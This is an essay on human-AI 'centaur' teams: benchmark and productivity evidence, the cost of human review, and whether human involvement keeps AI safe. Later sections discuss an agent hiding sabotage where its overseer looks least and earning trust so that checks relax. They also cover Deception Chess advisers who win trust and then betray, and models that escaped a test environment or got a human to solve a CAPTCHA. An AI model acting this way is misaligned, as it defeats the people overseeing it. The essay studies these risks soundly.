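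The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the length of any one horizon. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were unusually fast or slow, so a 27-hour horizon could really be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI, going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress was therefore easier than it looked, but this doesn't apply to the recent gains on long tasks.

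METR also tried tasks that depend more on judgement, and the models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is close to what Carlsmith calls conceptual research. That comparison may favour human judges, because people presumably set the standard for a good score. The failed designs are stronger evidence, because METR's staff design such tests professionally and know what they could use.

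Horizons may also be shorter in ordinary work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark estimates with data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and from Google about how their own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Naam attributes the gap to real work being much messier than the tests.

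The Remote Labor Index avoids part of this problem by using freelance projects that clients paid for. It measures how often an AI agent's result is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, though the professional still did better on most projects. But the index compares AI alone with a human alone, so it doesn't show whether a client should hire a professional who works with AI or use the AI by itself.

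Agents do best when someone has already located the problem. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which Berkeley researchers deleted the main contribution from the code of 48 published computer science papers and asked agents to write something better. Claude Opus 5.5 had five hours for each paper and succeeded on 28. That is impressive programming, but the agent could see from the gap in the code where an improvement was possible, while the original researchers had to find that out for themselves.

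### Would a maintainer accept the code?

The FrontierCode benchmark comes closer to measuring design. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built it with more than 20 open-source maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. The maintainers wrote the tasks and defined what they would accept (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and the rest earn marks for qualities such as good tests, style and staying within the scope of the request.

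The second version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), relies more on requirements that the instructions leave out. For example, the instructions may report a bug in one part of a program when a neighbouring part has the same bug, and a careful agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6 percent on the previous version and 45.5 percent on this one, while GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.3 to 42.8 percent. Anthropic has since reported 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

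Cognition says people have to intervene because models struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of their changes. These weaknesses would matter in the booking system too, but only some of them require a human. An agent can learn a project's conventions by reading its code, so a person who points them out is correcting a mistake that better agents may not make. If a constraint exists only in the user's head, the agent could ask about it, but FrontierCode is meant to reward agents that need few clarifications.

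A score of 49 percent does not mean that a human developer would do better, because Cognition's grading might also mark down work that real maintainers once approved. Its reference answer differs from the change the project originally accepted in 80 percent of the tasks, and its checks often found subtle cases that the original code had missed.

### Human involvement at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This does not prove that AI can do only the other 12 percent by itself, or that centaurs are better for the rest.

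The figure describes how the company works now, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the engineers had left the agents alone. An engineer steers a change when she notices that two rooms share a partition, but also when she passes on a client's colour preference or rewrites a working function in her own style. Only the first clearly improves the design through her own judgement. Humans can even be involved in every decision without producing synergy. In the heart-trace study, clinicians made every final decision and did worse than the AI alone.

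The 88 percent is still some evidence for centaurs. DeepMind has good reason to automate its own programming, and busy engineers would presumably stop steering changes that turned out just as well without them. But the engineers may not know which changes those are, because they rarely see what the agent would have done alone, and rules that require a person to approve code can outlast the weaknesses that justified them. DeepMind could test whether steering helps by choosing some changes at random, giving the agents the same brief and no further help, and checking months later whether that code had needed more repairs than the code engineers steered. The delay matters because a mistake like the one with the partition wouldn't show up in the first week.

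Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) also found no significant overall acceleration of the company's AI research, even though agents had automated parts of it. Writing code may not have been the bottleneck, and people may be unable to review code as fast as AI produces it. Neither explanation shows whether people improve the code. The share of changes that involve a human is also a poor guide to how much help agents will need in the future. As agents get better, companies will give them harder projects, so the share could stay near 88 percent even if agents no longer needed any help with the work they do today.

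## What does human involvement cost, and will it stay worth paying for?

An engineer can improve an AI agent's code and still not be worth involving, because her employer pays for her time and the work often stops until she is free to look at it. The test for synergy compares only the quality of the results, so it doesn't measure her pay or the delay.

### Centaur evaluations

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that researchers should make much more use of "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system do a task together. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, explains how such tests can take the person's time into account. It writes the score of a team as

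Y = f(K, L),

where K is the computing budget and L is the number of minutes of human time. Each AI model has its own f. Setting L to zero gives the score of the AI alone, setting K to zero gives the score of the human alone, and the third baseline is the team's score with both.

The formula also gives the marginal value of a human minute, which is how much the score changes when the person spends one more minute and the computing budget stays the same. Suppose that a panel marks the hospital's waiting-time tool after the analyst has spent different amounts of time on it:

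| Analyst's time | Score | Change per extra hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80 | |
| 1 hour | 86 | +6 |
| 10 hours | 89 | +0.33 |
| 40 hours | 88 | −0.03 |

An experiment that tested only the 40-hour team would find synergy, since the team's 88 is higher than the AI's 80. But nearly all of the gain came from the first hour, when she noticed that the tool counted transfers as new arrivals. The hospital should pay for that hour and probably not for the last 30 hours. It should also ask whether spending the same money on computing would have produced a larger gain.

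Haupt and Brynjolfsson want developers to adopt these tests partly because developers improve what they measure. If benchmarks only test AI working alone, companies will build systems that replace people rather than help them. Tests without people also can't directly measure how helpful or easy to understand a system is. These are good reasons to study teams, but they aren't evidence that teams do better, and a centaur evaluation could show that the best value of L is zero.

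Studies of people working with AI are expensive, and participants differ a lot in skill. The Stanford lab concedes that these studies also take longer and are harder to reproduce, and that nobody has yet built simulated participants that researchers widely trust. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) makes a similar proposal and says these difficulties can be overcome. It suggests starting with real problems from open-source software and comparing a human alone, an AI alone, a human-AI team working together in real time, and a human-AI team handing work back and forth.

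Another objection is that a team's score may not show who did the work, since an excellent programmer can get a good result from a poor model. Reporting all three baselines solves this but costs even more. A company that uses a team sees only the team's results, so it has to run the same task again to learn what the AI would have done alone. To save money, *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) suggests running a small number of tasks all three ways, then repeating a random selection of later ones. The company would be more likely to repeat a task if the missing result is hard to predict or the comparison is close, and less likely if repeating it is expensive.

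Somebody choosing between a centaur and an autonomous system only needs to repeat the tasks with the AI alone, which takes computing time but no expert time except for marking. Small advantages are still hard to confirm, because halving the team's lead quadruples the number of tasks required. When Khosravi and Huo reanalysed six clinical settings, they found no team that outperformed the AI, though a team did beat both the human alone and the AI alone on a coding benchmark designed for collaboration.

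Luo and colleagues say they built CentaurEval partly in response to the proposal for centaur evaluations. They report all three baselines, but everyone had the same one-hour limit, so the results can't show what an extra minute is worth. The Stanford lab says its own evaluations are still in preparation.

In *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring the value of a small amount of human time. They gave AI agents 322 simple jobs that clients of the freelance marketplace Upwork had paid for. Expert freelancers marked each result against a list of criteria. If a job failed, the agent could try again with the expert's comments. One round of comments raised the share of completed jobs from 40 to 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, from 20 to 32 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 20 to 34 percent for GPT-5.

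Yi and colleagues don't report a second attempt without comments, so the agents might have completed some of these jobs just by trying again. The comments also followed the marking criteria, so the experts were partly telling the agents what the markers wanted.

### What waiting for a person costs

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, describes how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it does. If a share p of the job becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

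speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and a person has to do 20 of them. An AI system does the other 80 hours of work 20 times faster, in 4 hours. The project now takes 24 hours, which is about 4.2 times as fast as before. Even an infinitely fast AI couldn't bring it below 20 hours. If the AI does the whole project alone at the same speed, it finishes in 5 hours.

Faster AI speeds up a project less when people do most of the work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, calculates that if writing a design takes a fifth of the total time, making that step 20 times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of only 1.235.

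The same paper warns that steps in real projects can overlap. A person can check one part while the AI builds another, which could bring the 24 hours closer to 20. But someone who starts at nine on Monday morning and works eight hours a day will finish her 20 hours at one o'clock on Wednesday afternoon at the earliest, 52 hours after she began.

An AI working alone could use that time to try again. In 24 hours it could make four full attempts at the project. If each attempt has a 40 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

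1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87.

Making several attempts helps only if somebody can tell which one succeeded. If a test can easily identify it, the AI alone succeeds 87 percent of the time, and a centaur that takes 24 hours has to do better than that. If nobody can tell, the hospital has to pick an attempt at random, so its chance of success stays at 40 percent and the centaur only has to beat that.

The 87 percent figure is optimistic because an AI system often repeats its mistakes. If it misunderstands what the hospital means by a "wait", it will probably do so in all four attempts. But the four attempts could take much less than a day, because they can run at the same time on separate computers. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that adding agents to a single job saved almost no time when most steps depended on earlier ones. Separate attempts at the whole job avoid this problem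 because they don't depend on each other.

Sometimes a person can recognise a good result when no test can. She may then help most by leaving the 20 hours of work to the AI and choosing among its four results. If she always recognised a good one, the chance of success would rise from 40 to 87 percent, and choosing might take her an hour or two. Real people would choose less reliably, as the Procter & Gamble participants did when they chose among their own ideas.

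Yi and colleagues give a formula for when the more expensive option is worth it. The value of a successful result has to be greater than

V* = (extra cost) / (extra chance of success).

At $100 an hour, 20 hours of human work cost $2,000. If the team succeeds 60 percent of the time and the AI alone 40 percent, the human is worth paying for when success is worth more than $2,000 / 0.2 = $10,000. But if results cost little to check and the AI can make four independent attempts, the AI alone succeeds more often than the team, and paying for the human isn't worthwhile however much success is worth.

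Human involvement is therefore most worthwhile where people can't easily check the results and speed matters little. Choosing a research programme is one example, since nobody can test four programmes in a day and an extra week makes almost no difference to five years of work. When the task is repairing a known security flaw in widely used software, people can usually check the fix easily, and speed matters.

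A team can also use a faster AI to do more work in the same time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* contrasts Gustafson's law, which describes this case, with Amdahl's law, which describes doing the same work in less time. The analyst could spend her usual three weeks on the tool while the AI tests it on ten years of records rather than one. Her time would then be less of an obstacle, although an AI working alone could run the larger test too.

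### Two studies of programmers

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that have been added to the product). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

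The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The company kept up mainly by moving review to AI:

| Share of pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

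People still reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, because there were so many more, and increasingly approved them without comment. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to approval than others of the same size by the same developer.

The study shows clearly that human review became a bottleneck, but it is less clear whether the company lost anything by reducing it. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which suggests that many of the missing reviews would have caught little. But developers mostly reverse changes when somebody notices a fault soon. If a booking system stores a divided hall as three separate rooms, nobody may notice the mistake until two groups arrive on the same evening. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss such defects, as well as code that becomes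 harder to maintain.

The developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so other changes may explain part of the doubling. The main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level, though some other methods gave smaller estimates. The company had many new projects and no limits on AI spending, so most companies would probably gain less.

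Human review may be declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so it may come from a few very active developers.

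A pull request is only one step towards software that people can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined later steps, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. It compared developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work on their own.

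| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits, or saved sets of changes | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, was up to 180 percent higher, but releases were only 30 percent higher. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work at later stages, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the work people do at the next. A value this far below 1 means that more code is a poor substitute for more review.

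By their model's estimates, if AI only wrote code, even an unlimited supply of it would raise output at the next stage by at most 59 percent. The gain would shrink at each later stage, and releases would rise by only about 9 percent. Agents have done better than this because they also help with the later stages.

However, the model assumes that AI output is worthless without human review unless the AI is good enough to need none, so it can't show that unreviewed software would be worse. Releases may also have lagged for reasons that have little to do with review, such as a lack of new ideas worth releasing. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps didn't increase. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or users didn't find them.

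Both studies show where work piles up when AI makes coding faster. Neither included an AI-only arm, so they don't show how much people improve the work at that stage. An hour of review delays the project as much as an hour in which the finished change sits in the reviewer's inbox, even if the review finds a serious flaw.

### Why a human edge may be temporary

People who expect human involvement to stop being worthwhile can point to chess, where human-AI teams' lead over engines nearly vanished, and to the rapid growth of METR's time horizons.

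The human may stop being worth her cost before she stops improving the result. Suppose her 20 hours cost $2,000 and the team succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the AI alone succeeds 40 percent of the time, involving her pays off when success is worth more than $4,000. If a new model alone succeeds 80 percent of the time and the team's rate stays at 90 percent, success has to be worth more than $20,000. There is still synergy, but fewer projects are valuable enough to justify paying her.

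As AI gets faster, it could also do more work in the time it spends waiting for a person. If the AI becomes 200 times as fast as a person, the team's project takes 20.4 hours, almost all of it human time. The AI alone needs half an hour, so it could make 40 attempts while the team makes one. When results can be checked, a human would need an enormous advantage to make up for those extra attempts.

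Some human contributions also make later ones less necessary, since developers can train new models on the corrections people made to old ones. Demirer and colleagues observe that the human bottleneck is already moving, because the first AI coding tools only helped write code while newer ones produce whole pull requests.

METR's trend comes from tasks with checkable answers, and chess has a fixed goal, so neither shows how long the human edge will last in research or design. Companies may also use better AI to attempt larger projects, which could keep people just as busy if human effort grows with project size, as it does in the model from *The Novelty Bottleneck*. But that model assumes that only people can handle the new parts of a project, which the other side denies. For any one task, it is safest to assume that the human edge will end, though nobody can say when.

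### Do people's wishes guarantee them a lasting role?

A more optimistic argument is that people will always have something to contribute because their wishes define success. However capable AI becomes, a booking system for a community centre is good only if it does what the people there want.

To find out what kind of contribution this is, imagine an AI that could perfectly predict the centre manager's answer to any question. If it could build an equally good system without asking her, her answers only provided information about what she wants. If the system is just as good but the choir objects that a person should have decided who gets the hall, it lacks her authority. She contributes capability only if her judgement makes the system better than it would be with a manager who wanted the same things but had worse judgement.

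By this test, what people contribute by knowing their own wishes is mostly information. No real AI can predict those wishes perfectly, so asking people will probably remain useful, but an autonomous system can ask them. This is a good reason to consult users, but not to keep a skilled designer on the project for three weeks.

Users can decide whether a team succeeds without being on it. For example, people who download apps decide which ones become popular, and they would still do so if AI made every app without human help.

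A harder case is a wish the manager hasn't formed yet. She may have no view on whether a youth club should be able to displace the choir until the club asks for a Tuesday evening. Until then, even an AI that could predict all her existing wishes perfectly would have none to predict on this question. She has to decide, and the booking system should then follow her decision. Better AI could not make her decision unnecessary as long as the centre wants it to be hers.

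People define success, but that doesn't guarantee that they will keep a lead in capability. If a wise manager would decide better than a careless one, there must be a standard beyond what the manager wants, such as fairness to both groups. An AI could in principle come to meet that standard better than she does. If there is no such standard and the answer is right only because she chose it, she is exercising authority rather than capability.

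The same is true in research. If a charity pays for work on a disease because it wants a cure, the charity's wishes define success, and the scientist's preferences matter only if they help her find a cure. She may be better than any AI at choosing experiments that could lead to one, but AI could surpass her at that skill, as at any other. Even then, the charity would still be entitled to decide which disease to work on.

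People may therefore keep a role that AI can't take from them just by becoming more competent, but they could lose it in other ways. Brynjolfsson (2022) warns in *The Turing Trap* that in a fully automated economy, people whose work was no longer needed would have little bargaining power, and their incomes would depend on whoever controlled the technology. Their say in decisions could also come to depend on those who control the technology. If the centre no longer needs the manager's skill, she will make the final decision on who uses the hall only as long as the centre's owners want her to.

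## Would relying on centaurs make AI safer?

If the manager's judgement improves the booking system, the centre's owners have a selfish reason to keep her involved. One argument for the safety of centaurs is that this kind of self-interest could keep people in control of AI.

The safety argument for centaurs begins with the danger of autonomous agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal. People influence an agent's work only through the initial instruction and their final verdict. If the agent has picked up a goal its developers didn't intend, or pursues the right goal by means nobody would allow, people may find out too late. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, gives two early examples from OpenAI. One model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another worked out how to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep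 programs out of websites.

A person who shapes the work sees it early enough to redirect it. If she also improves the result, a company that removes her will sell a worse product than its competitors. Competition usually pushes companies to automate, but in this case it would protect her influence.

A person who only approves the work has no such protection. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of a program that trades shares within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes, improving the program can never more than double the firm's trading speed, and the firm will lose to one without an overseer. Gwern also describes signs that operational pressure was turning the people who oversee US military drones into rubber stamps.

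Competition protects a person's place in a centaur only if she improves the result by more than her pay and the cost of the delay she adds. Even then, she may not have any influence over the dangerous part of the work. The hospital analyst might stay because she is good at defining a wait, while an agent decides unobserved how to handle patients' records. The protection also weakens as AI improves. If the human edge on any given task eventually ends, people will lose their commercial value around the time the systems become most capable, which is when losing control of them would do the most damage.

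### The Cyborgism proposal

The fullest proposal for keeping people in charge of AI's thinking was *Cyborgism*, a February 2023 LessWrong post by the alignment researchers Nicholas Kees and Janus (a pseudonym). They proposed that alignment researchers work with AI as "cyborgs", a term that came from Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture. Kees and Janus expected a powerful autonomous agent to eventually take control of the future from humanity unless people coordinated to prevent it. They wanted to use AI to do as much useful alignment research as possible before then, without making the takeover come sooner.

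OpenAI had recently published a plan to hand more and more alignment research to AI systems, with people mostly overseeing them. Kees and Janus objected that an AI research assistant needs the same abilities as a dangerous agent. They wanted to use base models, which developers have trained only to predict the next piece of text and have not yet turned into assistants. A base model continues whatever it is given, whether a story or a technical argument, and they argued that it doesn't steer the text towards a goal of its own. The properties that make it a poor assistant could be useful to a person who does the steering:

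| Property of a base model | Problem for an autonomous assistant | Use to a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small changes to the text lead to very different continuations | It drifts away from its goal | She can lead it in any direction |
| It works only from the text in front of it | It loses the thread of a long project | She can clear the text and get a fresh view |
| It isn't tied to one situation or character | It loses track of facts such as today's date | It will reason from strange or false premises |
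| Its quality varies widely | Nobody can rely on it | She can take many samples and keep the best |

Fixing these problems makes agents more capable. Kees and Janus also thought the fixes would be useful only briefly, because an AI assistant good enough to transform research would arrive shortly before an agent that could threaten humanity. They observed that training a model to be a helpful assistant narrows what it can produce.

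Their main tool was Loom, a program Janus built for writing with GPT-3. Loom generates several continuations of a text and saves them as branches of a tree. The user chooses a branch, edits it if she likes, and asks for more continuations from there. She can return to an earlier point at any time. Janus generated from a few to about 100 continuations at each step, and usually made the next choice within a paragraph. The largest tree had about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch had about 300.

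Sampling many continuations makes rare good ideas usable. If one continuation in 20 contains a useful idea, a batch of 40 has an 87 percent chance of containing at least one.

A person can also control the text a lot by choosing continuations, without writing anything. Someone who picks one of 16 continuations ten times in a row selects one of 16¹⁰ paths, or about a trillion. Janus reported that they could steer the text almost anywhere this way.

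Such a pair is a centaur, but Kees and Janus had a stricter ideal, in which "the human is the only one steering". Several commenters doubted this was possible. One pointed out that the model also steers, because it writes the continuations. Someone choosing among 16 continuations can't choose an idea that none of them contains, and she may not notice that it is missing.

Kees and Janus acknowledged that their plan might not help much, since most of the evidence was anecdotal. Janus admitted that GPT-3 had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research, and that Janus had mainly learned from it how language models behave.

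They also feared that the work would slide into building agents, and compared this to designing a missile. Better aim and a better shape make a missile more accurate, but nobody can predict the wind perfectly, so eventually the designer has to let the missile steer itself to improve its accuracy further. Likewise, once researchers have records of a person steering a model, they will be tempted to train a model to do the steering.

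They worried most that researchers trying to make AI more powerful would adopt the same tools. Keeping the tools secret or making them awkward for newcomers to use could help prevent this, but the better such barriers worked, the less the tools would probably speed up research.

Little seems to have come directly from the proposal. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed one output for that year, *Pantheon Interface*, and had no figure for how many people were working on the proposal. *Pantheon Interface* is a program in which a person types her thoughts one at a time and AI characters respond with comments and questions. Unlike most AI tools, it prompts the person instead of waiting for her to prompt it. She still does the thinking, although the questions can change what she thinks about. Nicholas Kees went on to co-found Mosaic Labs, which is developing a platform for group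 discussion.

Others have remained interested in AI that isn't an agent. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* describes "Scientist AI", a programme associated with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It aims to build models that explain and predict the world without pursuing goals, partly so that they can check the actions agents propose. Arb Research estimated that between one and ten people worked on it full-time. Meanwhile, the leading companies trained their models as agents, which Kees and Janus had hoped to avoid.

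### Would tools stay tools?

Gwern's essay offers an explanation. It replies to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who argued that advanced AI could take the form of a tool. In Karnofsky's terms, a tool calculates which action would be best and reports it to the user, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent also carries out the action.

Gwern makes an economic argument and an argument about intelligence. The economic argument is that people want results rather than advice. A driver, for example, would rather be at her destination than know the best route. When the AI is good enough, removing the person who carries out its advice saves time and money, and may be worthwhile even if the AI is worse in some other respect.

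The less obvious argument is that being able to act makes an AI system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a question and which experiment to run next. A medical trial that stops as soon as the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients in a fixed-size trial, and an AI that controls its own learning can save effort in a similar way. Gwern adds a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps.

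The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. If we similarly assume that a person working with the agent knows when her help isn't useful, the same reasoning favours centaurs. She can leave the agent alone in those cases, so the pair can match the agent, and it can do better whenever her help is useful. But in many of the experiments, people did not know when to hold back. The proof therefore doesn't show whether an agent performs better alone or with a human partner.

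It does count heavily against Cyborgism, which depends on the AI remaining a tool. The competition argument requires only that a person improve the result, and she can do that while working with an agent. But she then shares control with the agent, so she has to watch for goals it may be pursuing on its own.

*Tools want to become agents* argues that even a well-behaved tool may lead to an agent. Suppose someone asks it for the best plan to reach a goal with the available resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better than anything else at getting things done. The best plan may therefore be to let the AI pursue the goal itself, in which case a person who follows the advice will give up her own role.

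Gwern accepts that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents, but expects the pressure to use them to remain. Chess supports the direction of this prediction better than its timing. Gwern says that from around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games between centaurs, yet centaurs still held a small lead over engines in the 2014 Freestyle Battle.

### Improving the work without noticing deception

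A person can improve an AI system's work and still miss an attempt to deceive her. Synergy is an average over many cases, so it doesn't rule out a single failure that makes the system unsafe. The analyst may improve the waiting-time tool in many ways and never notice the few lines of code that send patient records somewhere they shouldn't go. In the reproducibility trial, trained researchers missed most of the known errors in published studies, even though nobody had tried to hide them.

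Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, ten of them are deliberate sabotage, and the analyst catches each attempt with a probability of 90 percent. The chance that she catches all ten is only

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

So at least one attempt succeeds about two times in three.

However, she may not have to catch them all. If the hospital withdraws the agent the first time she catches it, sabotage succeeds only if she misses the first attempt, which happens 10 percent of the time. This is a good reason to involve someone who knows the work well, since she is more likely than a distant approver to find a strange choice suspicious. But 90 percent is a generous assumption, because a deceptive system would choose sabotage where she looks least, and it could learn where that is by working with her every day. Gwern also points out that people check a system less as they come to trust it, and an agent that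 keeps producing good work earns trust.

So an analyst who works well with an AI isn't necessarily good at finding faults in its work. A hospital that cares about sabotage would need to test that skill separately, for example by planting faults in the code and counting how many the analyst finds.

### Taking advice from someone who may be lying

A persuasive AI system might also steer a person's decision while she believes the decision is her own. Zane (2023) tried to study this in *Deception Chess*, with people in the role of the AI. A weak player, advised by three stronger players, faced a chess program that would normally beat him. One adviser wanted him to win and the other two secretly wanted him to lose. He knew that some of the advice was dishonest but not which advisers were giving it.

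In the first game, the player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800 to 900 and the advisers around 1500 to 1600. Zane, the honest adviser, estimated the program's rating at 1200 to 1300. Alex won in about two and a half hours. He judged each suggested move on its merits instead of testing the advisers, and he avoided risky positions. He found this much easier than thinking of good moves himself, and noticed he was playing better than usual.

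This looks encouraging, but Alex never worked out whom to trust. Afterwards he gave one of the liars a 70 percent chance of being the honest adviser. On move 21 Zane recommended a queen move that would have been a serious mistake. The same liar talked Alex out of it by making up a worry that the queen might get trapped, which later analysis showed was a real danger. On move 30 Alex rejected Zane's correct suggestion because it involved a sacrifice and looked like a trick.

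The liars also had bad luck. One of them had planned to give Alex honest advice until he had earned his trust, and then betray him, but the program played so badly that the game ended first. An AI system that earned trust over months of good work could wait much longer before betraying its user.

In the second game, Max, who was new to chess, had three advisers rated about 1900, two of them liars. With time running out, Max captured a rook on a liar's advice, although the honest adviser insisted it was a horrible blunder. The opponent then took Max's queen and won. The gap in skill between Max and the advisers was wider than in the first game, and it hurt the honest adviser most. Max couldn't follow long sequences of moves, so the advisers had to appeal to general principles, which the liars could do just as easily.

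The organiser ran only two games, too few to show how the danger grows with the gap in skill. Max also had trouble with chess notation and didn't realise that there were two liars. Some readers wanted to discount the result because of this confusion. Others replied that people who take advice from advanced AI will be confused about basic things too.

If the pattern is real, a person is safer when she can judge a suggestion on its merits, as Alex did, than when she has to judge the adviser. The hospital analyst fits this pattern, since she could check her objection by looking at one patient's record. The pattern is much less reassuring for conceptual research, where there may be nothing to examine except the arguments. Both players also had an honest adviser to contradict the liars, whereas a person working with a single AI system may have none.

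Loom offers a partial defence. Janus found that seeing many continuations side by side made each one less affecting, because the model could clearly have written something else. Someone who reads five arguments for different conclusions is harder to sway than someone who reads one. But if the model has a goal of its own, all five may lead the reader towards it.

### Speeding up dangerous research

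Better centaurs could help people build dangerous AI sooner. Suppose alignment researchers need ten more years to make advanced AI safe, and other researchers will build it in eight. If centaurs double the speed of both groups, the alignment work will take five years, but the dangerous AI will arrive in four, giving governments half as long to respond. For safety to come first in this example, the speedup in alignment research would have to be more than 1.25 times the speedup in the other research.

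*Cyborgism* gives some reason to hope that centaurs would help alignment research more than research on making AI more capable. Kees and Janus describe capabilities research as mostly trial and error with quick results, and alignment research as wordier and more philosophical. People may add most where answers are hard to check. Companies that want more capable systems can use autonomous agents for work that a test can score, so they may gain little from better ways to involve people.

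This reply is weaker than it looks, because much of alignment research now consists of experiments too, and making AI more capable also requires judgement about which ideas to pursue. Kees and Janus themselves considered this the weakest part of their plan. One commenter expected the opposite problem, citing Amdahl's law to argue that the human would be such a bottleneck that research would speed up by less than 50 percent. If he was right, cyborgs would pose little danger of this kind, but they also wouldn't help alignment much.

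### Loss of skill

The competition argument depends on people staying good at their work. Gwern suggests that they become "deskilled", like drivers who follow a navigation system without watching the road, and eventually cause more errors than they correct. A company would then gain by removing them, and their oversight would be worth little anyway.

Recent evidence supports part of this worry. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. But the drop is worrying because it appeared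 within months and in doctors who had already done thousands of examinations.

People may also fail to develop the skill in the first place. In a 2026 experiment, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who let it write the code. The experiment measured learning over about an hour, so it doesn't show what happens over a career.

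Despite these results, some centaurs may keep or even improve their skills. Someone who challenges the designs an AI system proposes may get more practice at judging designs than she would by writing code. Kees and Janus expected cyborgs to become the best human overseers, because long experience would teach them how a model normally behaves and help them notice problems. Their evidence was mainly Janus's own experience. Chess players also became skilled at managing engines, but that is a different skill from finding good moves. An overseer of AI research needs to understand the research as well as the AI system.

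An employer can protect people's skills by having them do some of the work without AI, as the doctors could in some of their examinations. This takes more time and, while the AI is better, lowers quality somewhat. A company under competitive pressure has little reason to accept that, because skills decline slowly and the savings from skipping unaided work are immediate. So competition, which is supposed to keep skilled people involved, can also erode the skills that make them worth employing.

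### If people no longer improve the results

When the AI alone does better than the team, competition no longer gives a reason to keep the human involved. Keeping her then means accepting worse or slower results for the sake of safety, either by choice or because a rule requires it.

Sometimes an organisation should choose this even out of self-interest. Suppose that working without the analyst would be worth an extra $50,000 a year to the hospital, but that she lowers the yearly chance of a disastrous failure from 2 to 1 percent. She is worth keeping if such a failure would cost more than

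$50,000 / 0.01 = $5 million.

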